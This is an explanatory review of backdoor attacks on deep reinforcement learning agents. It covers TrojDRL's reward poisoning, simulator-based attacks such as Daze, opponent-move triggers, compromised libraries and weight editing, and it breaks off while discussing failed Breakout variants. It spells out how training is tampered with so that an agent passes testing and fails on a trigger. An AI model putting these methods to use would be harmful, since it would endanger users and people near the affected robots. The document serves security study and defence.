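# Backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and why untargeted ones escape defences built for targeted ones

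## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and what a backdoor in it is

A backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent is hidden behaviour that an attacker implants by tampering with the agent's training. The behaviour appears only when the agent observes a trigger, which is a pattern or event the attacker chose. Otherwise the agent performs about as well as one trained without tampering, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A targeted backdoor makes the agent take one action that the attacker fixed in advance, while an untargeted backdoor makes it act badly without forcing any single action. Researchers have studied backdoors in image classifiers since 2017 and in reinforcement learning agents since 2019.

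Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists games, autonomous driving and robotics among the uses of deep reinforcement learning.

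### One game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation page lists four actions: do nothing, serve the ball, move right and move left. The agent receives the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. It has five lives and earns points for each brick it destroys, with the number of points depending on the brick's colour.

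At each time step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. A single image is not enough to serve as the state, because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, therefore gave their Atari networks the last four images at once, shrunk and converted to greyscale. Strictly speaking, the observation is what the agent receives and the state is the full situation of the game, but many papers on backdoors use the two words interchangeably.

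This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $M = (S, A, R, T, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

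The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the function that gives its probability of taking each action in an observed state. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a brick that falls a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% of a brick that falls immediately. The return is the plain sum of the rewards when $\gamma = 1$.

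Breakout shows why the return matters more than any single reward. Points come only from hitting bricks, so an agent that lets the ball drop loses nothing at that instant, but it misses the points from all the bricks it will no longer hit. Likewise, moving the paddle left earns nothing by itself, but it can put the paddle under the ball when it comes down many steps later.

### Actor, critic and advantage

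To learn from delayed rewards, an agent needs some estimate of how good its situation is and how good each action would be. Two functions do this. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy picks the action as well, so it is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy would choose each action. The difference between them is the advantage:

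$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. Moving left would save it and has an action value of 8, while the other three actions each have a value of 4. An untrained policy that picks all four actions equally often gives the state a value of 5, so moving left has an advantage of +3 and each other action has an advantage of −1. Now suppose the ball has broken through the wall and is bouncing around behind it, destroying bricks whatever the paddle does. All four action values might be 20, which makes the state value 20 and every advantage zero. The second state is far better than the first, but the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another in it.

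An actor-critic method trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate $V$. (In practice the two often share most of their layers.) After each short stretch of play the method nudges the actor's weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more probable, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The update makes the action more likely in that state and similar ones if the advantage was positive, and less likely if it was negative. Training also adjusts the critic's weights $\theta_V$ to reduce the squared error $(R_t - V_{\theta_V}(s_t))^2$ between the return that followed and the value the critic predicted.

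The true advantage is unknown, so the method estimates it from play. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the discounted rewards of the next $k$ steps, add the critic's discounted value for the state reached at the end, and subtract the critic's value for the state at the start:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

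Subtracting the critic's value makes the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. The method is vulnerable because rewards are the formula's only measure of good play, so anyone who can change a reward can change the advantage of the action that earned it.

Mnih and colleagues built on this with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which runs many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and has all of them update shared weights. TrojDRL, a 2019 system described below, first demonstrated a backdoor on A3C. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm in the same family that also uses advantages to update the policy. PPO reuses each batch of play for several updates. Reusing a batch this way tends to push the policy too far, so PPO takes the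 ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with that band and −0.39 with no limit.

### Training data of the agent's own making

A reinforcement learning agent's actions during training affect what data it learns from next, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures regardless of its guesses. Huang and colleagues point out that the training algorithm and even the network's random starting weights affect which states the agent meets. For example, a Breakout agent that never returns the ball will never train on a half-destroyed wall. Mnih and colleagues call the resulting data non-stationary, meaning that its distribution shifts as the policy changes.

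Poisoning an agent is harder than poisoning a classifier in one respect. An attacker can change a picture's label and know that the pair will be in a classifier's training data, but an agent's actions partly determine what data it trains on, and a change at one step can alter what comes after it. The advantage formula also carries influence backwards, because a reward at one step enters the estimates for up to $k-1$ steps before it. This helps the attacker, since one altered reward affects several neighbouring decisions, including decisions in states that the attacker never touched.

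### Backdoors in image classifiers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the idea of a backdoor into deep learning. In its scenario, training a large network is expensive, so many users have a cloud provider do it or download a network that somebody else has trained. The user then tests the network on images held back for testing and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this test but give a different answer from an honestly trained one whenever an image contains a secret trigger.

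Gu and colleagues reached both goals by adding pictures with the trigger and false labels to the training set. With handwritten digits, they tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a normally trained network, and the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered digits. With American traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

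In another version, the stickered signs in the training data were given random wrong labels, so the network had no single answer to learn. Its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on stickered ones. A network without a backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on stickered ones. Its accuracy also fell because a sticker covers part of the sign, and any careful definition of a backdoor has to subtract that effect.

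Retraining did not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

### The formal objectives

Return, the total reward an agent collects, replaces accuracy as the measure of its performance. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues write $J(\pi, \mathcal{E})$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mathcal{E}$. Let $\pi$ be an honestly trained policy, $\tilde\pi$ the infected one, $\mathcal{E}$ the clean environment and $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ the same environment with the trigger present. The attacker has three goals.

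Without the trigger, the infected agent should score about as well as the honest one:

$$|J(\pi, \mathcal{E}) - J(\tilde\pi, \mathcal{E})| < \epsilon_1$$

With the trigger, it should score as far below the honest agent as possible:

$$\text{maximise} \quad J(\pi, \tilde{\mathcal{E}}) - J(\tilde\pi, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})$$

And the trigger should leave the honest agent more or less undisturbed:

$$|J(\pi, \mathcal{E}) - J(\pi, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})| < \epsilon_2$$

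As with the stickered signs, this last requirement excludes harm that the trigger would do even to an honest agent. A black square over the whole Breakout screen would not be a backdoor, because an honest agent would fail too. In the preprint of the same work, Kiourti and colleagues (2019) measured the damage as the honest agent's score without the trigger minus the infected agent's score with it. The two measures differ by exactly the amount that the trigger changes the honest agent's score. That amount is less than $\epsilon_2$, so the choice of measure hardly matters as long as the requirement holds.

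The tolerances $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are hard to set because even honest training gives erratic results. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each pairing of game and algorithm and kept only those within 80% of the maximum score; for some pairings, only one policy qualified. A backdoor that modestly lowers the agent's benign return, its score when no trigger is present, could therefore be mistaken for an unlucky training run.

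Later papers state the requirement of normal behaviour differently, and some make it stricter. Rathbun and colleagues compare the state values of the infected and honest policies, averaged evenly over all states, so states that a good player seldom reaches count as much as common ones. Yu and colleagues go further and require the infected policy to give nearly the same action probabilities as a clean one on clean inputs. Two policies can earn the same return without meeting this requirement. In Breakout, for example, an infected player could dig through the left side of the wall and an honest one through the right, and both could finish with the same score despite choosing different actions most of the time. A defender might notice this difference by comparing actions, but not by comparing scores alone.

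The definitions also differ on what should happen once the trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues study attacks on single decisions, which succeed when the agent takes one chosen action in triggered states, regardless of the effect on the score. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the outcome of the game instead. An infected policy behaves as a winning policy until the trigger appears, then fails, either by taking random unsuitable actions or by losing as fast as it can. Definitions based on return or outcome are the natural choice for untargeted backdoors, because there is no chosen action to count.

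### How backdoors differ from other attacks

Backdoors are easy to confuse with other ways of making an agent fail. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which the attacker interferes. Poisoning happens during training, and evasion happens after deployment. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data at the time of use, because the attacker must first teach the trigger and later present it.

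An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, after training, so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. Huang and colleagues tested such inputs on agents trained to play four Atari games with three training algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit colour. The attacker has to compute the alteration from the target network or from a similar one trained on the same task, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger beforehand and trains the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of an input and treat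 them specially.

Reward poisoning interferes only with training. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines it as changing the reward $r_t$ to $r_t + \delta_t$ at each step so that the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacks in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) aim only for a bad policy, and they produce one in most of the paper's experiments by corrupting the rewards of a small fraction of training steps. There is no trigger, so the agent plays badly all the time. It therefore fails the requirement that a backdoored agent earn a normal return in a clean environment, and a user who tests it before deployment has a fair chance of noticing. Reward poisoning and backdoor attacks differ in their aims. Many backdoor attacks also falsify rewards,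 but they do so on the triggered steps and try to leave the rest of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

An adversarial opponent is the hardest case to separate from a backdoor. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained without tampering. They kept the robots' policies fixed and trained new opponents solely to beat them. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial one won 86%, even though it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner stopped moving competently. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, so the harm came from what the runner observed and not from physical obstruction. Strange behaviour alone was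 not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

To an observer, this looks just like a backdoor, because a competent agent fails when it sees something peculiar. Some backdoors even work through an opponent. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) divides backdoor attacks on agents into those that alter the observation directly and those in which an opponent's sequence of moves is the trigger. But Gleave and colleagues searched for a weakness that honest training had left behind, whereas a backdoor attacker puts the weakness there during training. To tell the two apart by behaviour, a defender would need to test an honestly trained agent against the same opponent, and a user who has outsourced the training usually doesn't have one.

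## What an attacker can see and change

A company that trains an agent for a customer can alter any part of the training. Other attackers have much less access, such as the developer of a simulator, who may never touch the machine on which the customer's agent learns. Papers on backdoors set out these differences in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see and change, and when. The threat model determines which attacks are possible and what evidence a defender might find.

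### Strong and weak attackers

Kiourti and colleagues defined two threat models for TrojDRL. In the first, a strong attacker can see the agent's network and alter the state, action and reward as they pass between agent and environment. This model fits a user who rents training from a cloud provider or gets a finished policy from an untrusted source. In the second, a weak attacker controls only the state and reward that the environment sends out. This model fits a user who trains on a trusted machine but with a hacked simulator.

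Controlling the agent's actions saves the attacker time. A strong attacker who puts a trigger on the Breakout screen can replace the agent's move with the one they want to teach. A weak attacker has to wait until the agent happens to make that move, and must also go unnoticed by a user who may be monitoring the training. Even so, Kiourti and colleagues found that weak access was enough to implant a backdoor. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) argues that altering actions works against the attacker anyway, because it is easier to detect and makes the resulting policy more conservative.

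Neither of TrojDRL's attackers may change the learning algorithm or the design of the networks. Kiourti and colleagues impose this limit so that the infected agent can still play as well as an uninfected one when no trigger is present. TrojDRL also fixes in advance which training steps it will alter, regardless of how the agent is playing. Although the two attackers have different access, either can attempt a targeted or an untargeted backdoor.

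### Deciding during the game or after it

The 2024 SleeperNets paper added a distinction based on timing. An inner-loop attacker interferes while the agent is playing. At each step they see the current state and must decide at once whether to add the trigger. They then see the agent's action and can change the reward, but they do not know how the game will turn out. An outer-loop attacker waits until the agent finishes an episode (one complete game or run), then reads the whole record of states, actions and rewards. They choose which steps to alter, and by how much, before the learning algorithm uses the record.

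This distinction has no real counterpart for image classifiers, because later events don't change the value of a picture's label. In a game, rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them. Kiourti and colleagues put the gap between two paddle hits in Breakout at roughly 20 states. An inner-loop attacker who changes the reward for a paddle movement therefore may not know whether that movement will save the ball, but an outer-loop attacker can check whether it did.

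A trigger that appears during play can change the agent's next action and everything after it, but one that the attacker adds to the record afterwards cannot, because the agent has already acted on the clean screen. SleeperNets and its 2025 successor, Q-Incept, both use outer-loop access and achieve near-perfect attack success rates on Atari games. When an agent learns entirely from recorded data, an attacker can poison the dataset before training starts, as in the BAFFLE attack.

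The two papers by Rathbun and colleagues differ on how much access an outer-loop attack needs. In 2024, they wrote that it needs no more than an inner-loop attack. In their 2026 paper on untrusted simulators, they write that it requires a more invasive attacker, often one with malware that can reach the memory of the victim's machine. The papers differ because the earlier one assumes that the attacker has already broken into the training machine and can therefore reach both the live game and the finished record. Someone who controls only the simulator can reach the game but not the record.

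### Daze: a backdoor without access to rewards

Even TrojDRL's weak attacker changes rewards, but many simulators do not handle rewards. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two physics simulators common in robotics, receive actions and return states. The user's code can compute the reward separately, so the simulator's developer cannot read or alter it. Rathbun and colleagues showed in 2026 that a developer without access to rewards can still implant a backdoor, using an attack they call Daze.

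On a small share of training steps, Daze makes the simulator show the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, play continues as though the trigger had never appeared. If it responds with anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a short while. Random actions usually lead to bad results, so the user's unmodified reward code produces a lower return. The agent therefore learns to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger.

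The attack depends on random behaviour being bad for the task. To make this precise, Rathbun and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ reasonable if, in every state $s$,

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim U(A)}\left[Q_\pi(s,a')\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average value of an action drawn uniformly at random from the set of actions $A$. A reasonable policy therefore always does better than it would by choosing its next action at random. The assumption is that for every unreasonable policy, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state.

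Under this assumption, the paper proves two theorems about any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator. First, the policy takes the target action in every triggered state. Second, it is also optimal for the original task when no trigger is present. The second result follows almost directly from the first, since an agent that always takes the target action avoids the random actions and so faces effectively the original task. The proofs also require that triggered states never occur naturally. Deep reinforcement learning only approximates optimal policies, so the theorems do not guarantee that the attack succeeds in any particular training run.

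The assumption does not always hold in Breakout, where a random action is as good as any other while the ball is bouncing behind the wall. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work as long as the agent can later reach states where random actions hurt its performance. Their experiments support this, with an attack success rate of 97.6% on Breakout.

The researchers trained agents with PPO on four Atari games and three MuJoCo tasks. On the Atari games, Daze had success rates of 97.6% to 99.9%, against 100% for SleeperNets, which can read and alter rewards. Benign returns were close to or above those of untampered agents. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent controls a simulated body with continuous movements, so success means coming close to the target action. Daze succeeded 92.4% to 98.5% of the time, TrojDRL 20.3% to 65.5%, and SleeperNets at most 7.5%. The researchers had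 to adapt TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which were designed for a fixed list of actions, to continuous movement, so part of the gap may come from the adaptation.

Daze's poisoning rate also understates how much the attack interferes with training. In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger appeared on 1% of training steps, but the simulator carried out random actions on a further 0.19% to 2.0%, bringing the total to about three times the stated rate in the hardest case. The attack was less reliable with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values instead of training a separate actor. On Breakout, it reached only 74.1% at the poisoning rate used for the PPO agents.

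### From the simulator to a real robot

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two infected policies from simulation to physical robots. One drove a small wheeled robot that had to wait for another robot before crossing an intersection. With the trigger in view, the robot accelerated and hit the other one. The second policy controlled a larger robot that carried a ball on a plate to a table. With the trigger in view, this robot turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball. Both robots behaved properly without the trigger. The researchers say this is the first transfer of such a backdoor to real hardware. They support the hardware demonstration with videos and speed measurements, but the success rates they give for the two tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from simulation.

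Other evidence suggests that simulated success rates can be a poor guide to physical ones. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. Their attacker could place something in front of the camera but could not change the laser readings, so the same trigger reached the policy alongside different readings on each run. With PPO-trained policies, TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% of trials and SleeperNets in 21.3%, even though the researchers had varied the trigger's appearance during training to prepare both attacks for physical conditions. Their own attack, designed for this partial control, reached 83.5%. They did not test Daze. The older attacks' low scores show that an attacker who can change any pixel in a simulator may lose much of that advantage outside it,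 though the loss is not inevitable.

### Triggers that unfold over time

The attacks so far use triggers that fit into one observation. An agent with memory can also respond to something it saw earlier, or to a sequence of events.

A recurrent neural network carries information from one step to the next. A common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), learns which information to keep. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), Yang, Iyer and colleagues used an LSTM agent that had to cross a grid without falling into holes and could see only the squares next to it. When the researchers showed the trigger for a single step, the agent headed for the attacker's destination and kept going after the trigger disappeared. On the same map without the trigger, it went to the user's destination. The network had learned to remember whether the trigger had appeared, as if that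 were a hidden part of the game's state.

The harmful behaviour need not start when the trigger appears. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could design it to wait for a critical decision, by which time a defender would struggle to identify the cause. They also describe a difficulty for the attacker. Unintended patterns can switch the backdoor on or off, so a user might notice strange behaviour before any attack takes place.

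*BackdooRL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) attacks an agent that has memory, using another player's moves as the trigger. This lets the attacker set off the backdoor without editing what the victim observes. For example, a driver can change what a self-driving car's camera sees by driving in front of it. In the paper's threat model, the attacker is a developer with full control over training. The user can examine the finished program for suspicious structure but cannot recognise a backdoor in the network's weights.

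The developer first trains one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. They then record games in which the victim plays to win until the opponent makes the trigger moves, and then plays to lose. They train a single LSTM network to imitate these games. The victim needs to lose quickly because the network's memory of the trigger fades, usually within a few hundred steps.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four contests between simulated robots, with 1,000 games in each condition:

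| Contest | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Ties without trigger | Ties with trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7% | 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid robots | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sumo, humanoid robots | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2% | 54.7% |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the victim did not always lose more often. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, its losses dropped from 52.2% to 20.8% because most games ended in ties. The baseline was two normal agents playing each other. The experiment did not test a normal agent against an opponent that makes the trigger moves, so some of the change could come from those moves rather than from the backdoor. Further training on normal games recovered 6.8 to 15.2 points of the win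 rate in three contests and lowered it in the fourth.

BackdooRL needs complete access to implant the backdoor but very little to trigger it. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) removed the need for complete access. Users often train an agent against a downloaded opponent. In the paper's attack, SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), this opponent normally plays to win but occasionally makes the trigger moves. If the learning agent responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose, and the agent collects genuine rewards for winning.

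In SCAB, the opponent makes only legal moves and never touches the learning agent's observations, rewards or network. With triggers in 3% of the training data, Liu and colleagues recorded peak success rates above 90% and cut the victim's return by about 80%. Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as the first backdoor attack without access to rewards, but SCAB already fitted that description. SCAB can only be used where the training environment has a second agent, which Daze does not need.

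A trigger can also be a relation between successive observations. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that assigns computing jobs to ten machines in a cloud data centre. Their trigger was a pattern in how the incoming jobs changed from one to the next, although each job looked ordinary by itself. An outsider could deliver this trigger by submitting jobs, without hacking the scheduler.

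In Yu and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains the agent and inverts the reward for a limited time after the trigger pattern appears, so the agent learns to make choices that are normally bad. They report average performance of 97.8% without the trigger and an average attack success rate of 97.5%. They kept both the trigger and its effect to at most ten steps, because learning longer dependencies would take a larger network and more training.

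These triggers are a problem for any defence that checks one observation at a time. *Plan2Cleanse* notes that a trigger may last tens or hundreds of steps, and that earlier defences which leave the policy unchanged mostly dealt with single-step triggers. The defender it assumes can query the agent and see states, actions and rewards, but not the weights or training data. Such a defender has to search sequences of events, which far outnumber single observations.

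### Tampering before and after training

Attackers do not need to be present during training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) trace an agent's supply chain from downloaded code and software libraries to the file of trained weights. They demonstrate one attack that begins before training and another that takes place after it.

The first, TrojanentRL, is placed in the rollout buffer, which stores recent play until the learning algorithm uses it. Users seldom inspect this component. When the trigger appears, a malicious version alters the stored observations and rewards, so every agent that trains with it acquires the backdoor. Retraining with the same library does not help, even from scratch and with a different network. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack survives every defence based on retraining, but this is true only while the defender keeps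 using the compromised component.

In three of six Atari games, the TrojanentRL agent took the target action at least 96.7% of the time. In Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, it did so only 23.5% to 31.3% of the time, but its return still fell by 41% to 78% when the trigger appeared. Counting target actions alone would therefore have understated the harm.

Vyas and colleagues judge TrojanentRL comparable to TrojDRL, but the 26.9% attack success rate they measured for TrojDRL on Breakout is far below other results. Kiourti and colleagues had reported at least 99% on every game they tested, and Rathbun and colleagues later measured 98.5% on Breakout. The training set-ups differed, so the comparison between the two attacks deserves caution.

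The second attack, InfrectroRL, alters a trained policy by editing a small number of its weights. The edited neurons form a path through the network that stays inactive on ordinary observations and pushes the policy towards the target action when the trigger appears. The attacker needs no training data and only minutes of computing time, and could upload the altered file to a model-sharing site under a name close to the original's. On the same six games, the agent took the target action in at least 99.25% of triggered cases and kept between 85% and 100% of its normal performance when the trigger was absent.

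Vyas and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the edit is hard to notice. On clean observations, the altered policy earns the same return as a copy of the original with the edited neurons removed. For a network with one hidden layer and continuous actions, they bound the difference in return between the original policy $\pi$ and this reduced copy $\pi_p$:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \leq 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

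Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $d$ limits how much the probabilities of the next state differ, $B$ grows with the size of the removed weights, and $\sigma$ is the amount of randomness in the policy's actions. The smaller the removed weights, the less the return can change.

However, the bound is weak in practice. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, no two policies can differ in return by more than $200\,r_{\max}$, but the bound's first term alone exceeds this once $d$ is greater than about 0.01. The measured game scores are better evidence that the edit is hard to notice. In the same experiments, two defences that removed TrojDRL's backdoors failed against InfrectroRL.

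Vyas and colleagues cite real compromises of general software as evidence that supply chains are vulnerable. In one, a malicious package replaced a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. None of these cases was a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent. The paper recommends checking software integrity, tracking where models come from, and watching for abnormal behaviour during use.

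### The threat models side by side

New papers often call the assumptions of earlier ones unrealistic. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who could already read and alter the victim's training would not need a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues call direct manipulation of a training machine's memory impractical. But the attacks can't simply be ranked by how much access they need, because they need different kinds. Daze requires control of the simulator but not access to rewards, while an attacker using InfrectroRL has to rewrite the policy itself but can do so without taking part in training.

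| Attack | What the attacker controls | When they act | Realistic setting | What a defender could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong attacker | States, actions and rewards | At each training step | Outsourced or cloud training | Often only the finished policy |
| TrojDRL, weak attacker | States and rewards | At each training step | A hacked simulator | Odd observations; rewards that do not fit the game |
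| SleeperNets | Recorded states and rewards | After each episode | Malware on the training machine | Differences between the game and its stored record |
| Daze | States and how the simulator carries out actions | At each training step | A simulator from a malicious developer | Odd observations; random actions in place of the agent's own; the simulator's code, if available |
| BackdooRL | The whole training process | Throughout training | A policy from a malicious developer | The finished policy; sudden failure after certain opponent moves |
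| SCAB | Only the moves of another agent | During training games | A downloaded training partner | A partner that sometimes loses on purpose |
| Temporal-pattern backdoor | Training data and rewards | Throughout training | Outsourced training | A run of bad decisions after individually ordinary inputs |
| TrojanentRL | One software component | Before training, with effects throughout it | A compromised library | The library's code; a backdoor that returns after retraining |
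| InfrectroRL | The finished weights | After training | An altered copy on a model-sharing site | Differences from a trusted original file |

Some of these traces are easier to check than others. Rathbun and colleagues note that a reward is a single number, usually fixed by the state and action, so a user can recompute it and look for discrepancies. This check would not detect Daze, because its rewards are all correct. A user could in principle see Daze's random actions and altered observations, but honest developers also add random disturbances to simulators to prepare agents for the real world. The researchers recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the user can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss things.

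## How a few poisoned steps teach a fixed response

An actor-critic agent makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. In TrojDRL's targeted attack, the attacker exploits this by arranging the rewards so that one action looks much better than all the others whenever the trigger is on the screen. Kiourti and colleagues described the attack in a 2019 preprint and a 2020 paper at the Design Automation Conference. They found that the attacker had to make the other actions look worse as well as reward the chosen one.

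### Making the alternatives look worse

TrojDRL gives a reward of +1 when the agent takes the target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other action. If the reward were +1 whatever the agent did, the critic would learn to expect it and no action would seem better than another, as happens in Breakout when the ball is bouncing behind the wall. Kiourti and colleagues therefore argue that the value of a triggered state cannot be high, since every action in a high-valued state seems like a good decision.

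A one-step example shows the effect. Suppose the agent sees the trigger, picks each of Breakout's four actions with equal probability, and the game then stops, so that later rewards play no part. The value of the triggered state is the average reward:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{4}(+1) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-1) = -0.5$$

The advantages follow by subtraction:

$$A(\text{target}) = 1 - (-0.5) = 1.5 \qquad A(\text{other}) = -1 - (-0.5) = -0.5$$

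The update makes the target action more likely and the other three less likely. As the agent learns, the numbers change. If it takes the target action with probability $p$, the value of the state is $2p - 1$, which gives these results:

| Probability of the target action | Value of the triggered state | Advantage of the target action | Advantage of each other action |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
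| 50% | 0.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.80 | +0.20 | −1.80 |
| 99% | +0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 |

By the last row, the triggered state has nearly the highest value possible, and the backdoor is firmly in place. The attack therefore doesn't need the value to stay low. It works because the reward for the target action is always 2 higher than the reward for any other action, so an agent that has learned the response still receives a strong correction on the rare occasions when it takes another action.

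The table describes a weak attacker, who lets the agent choose its own actions. In the preprint, Kiourti and colleagues' strong attacker forces the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest. In the one-step example, rewards of +1 and −1 are then equally common, so the critic's estimate settles near 0. The target action keeps an advantage of about +1 no matter how well the agent has learned it, and the agent keeps receiving −1 for other actions.

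In a real game, the agent also collects whatever rewards come after the triggered step. If a move loses the ball, the agent misses all the bricks it would have hit with it, and a false reward of +1 may not make up for that. Rathbun and colleagues later proved that fixed rewards of this kind fail in some tasks, however large they are.

### The Atari experiments

Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents trained with a variant of A3C designed to run on a single machine. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017) introduced the variant. Unlike A3C, it updates the shared network only after every copy of the game has finished a few steps. The published settings use 32 copies and five steps per copy, so each update draws on 160 steps.

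The conference paper covers five games: Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel grey square in the top left corner of the image, away from the gameplay. In each game, Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%, at regular intervals throughout training. The trained agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was present.

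The agents met the other requirements for a backdoor. Without the trigger, they scored about as well as normally trained agents, but with it they scored poorly and, in most of the games, lost a life much sooner than a normal agent would. The preprint, which adds Pong as a sixth game, reports that the square had no effect on a normal agent's performance, so the square itself did not make the game harder.

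Kiourti and colleagues kept the false rewards within the normal range of −1 to +1 so that they would attract less attention. But Breakout gives points for bricks and never takes points away, so a user who looked for negative rewards would know that something was wrong.

### Variants that failed on Breakout

Kiourti and colleagues also tried several versions of the attack that did not work. They show each failure as a training curve for Breakout, without success rates or repeated runs. They say little about the causes, so explaining the failures takes some inference.

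Three of the variants each used the usual 20,000 poisoned states but put them all at the very beginning, in the middle or at the very end of training. All three failed, so success does not depend only on the number of poisoned steps.

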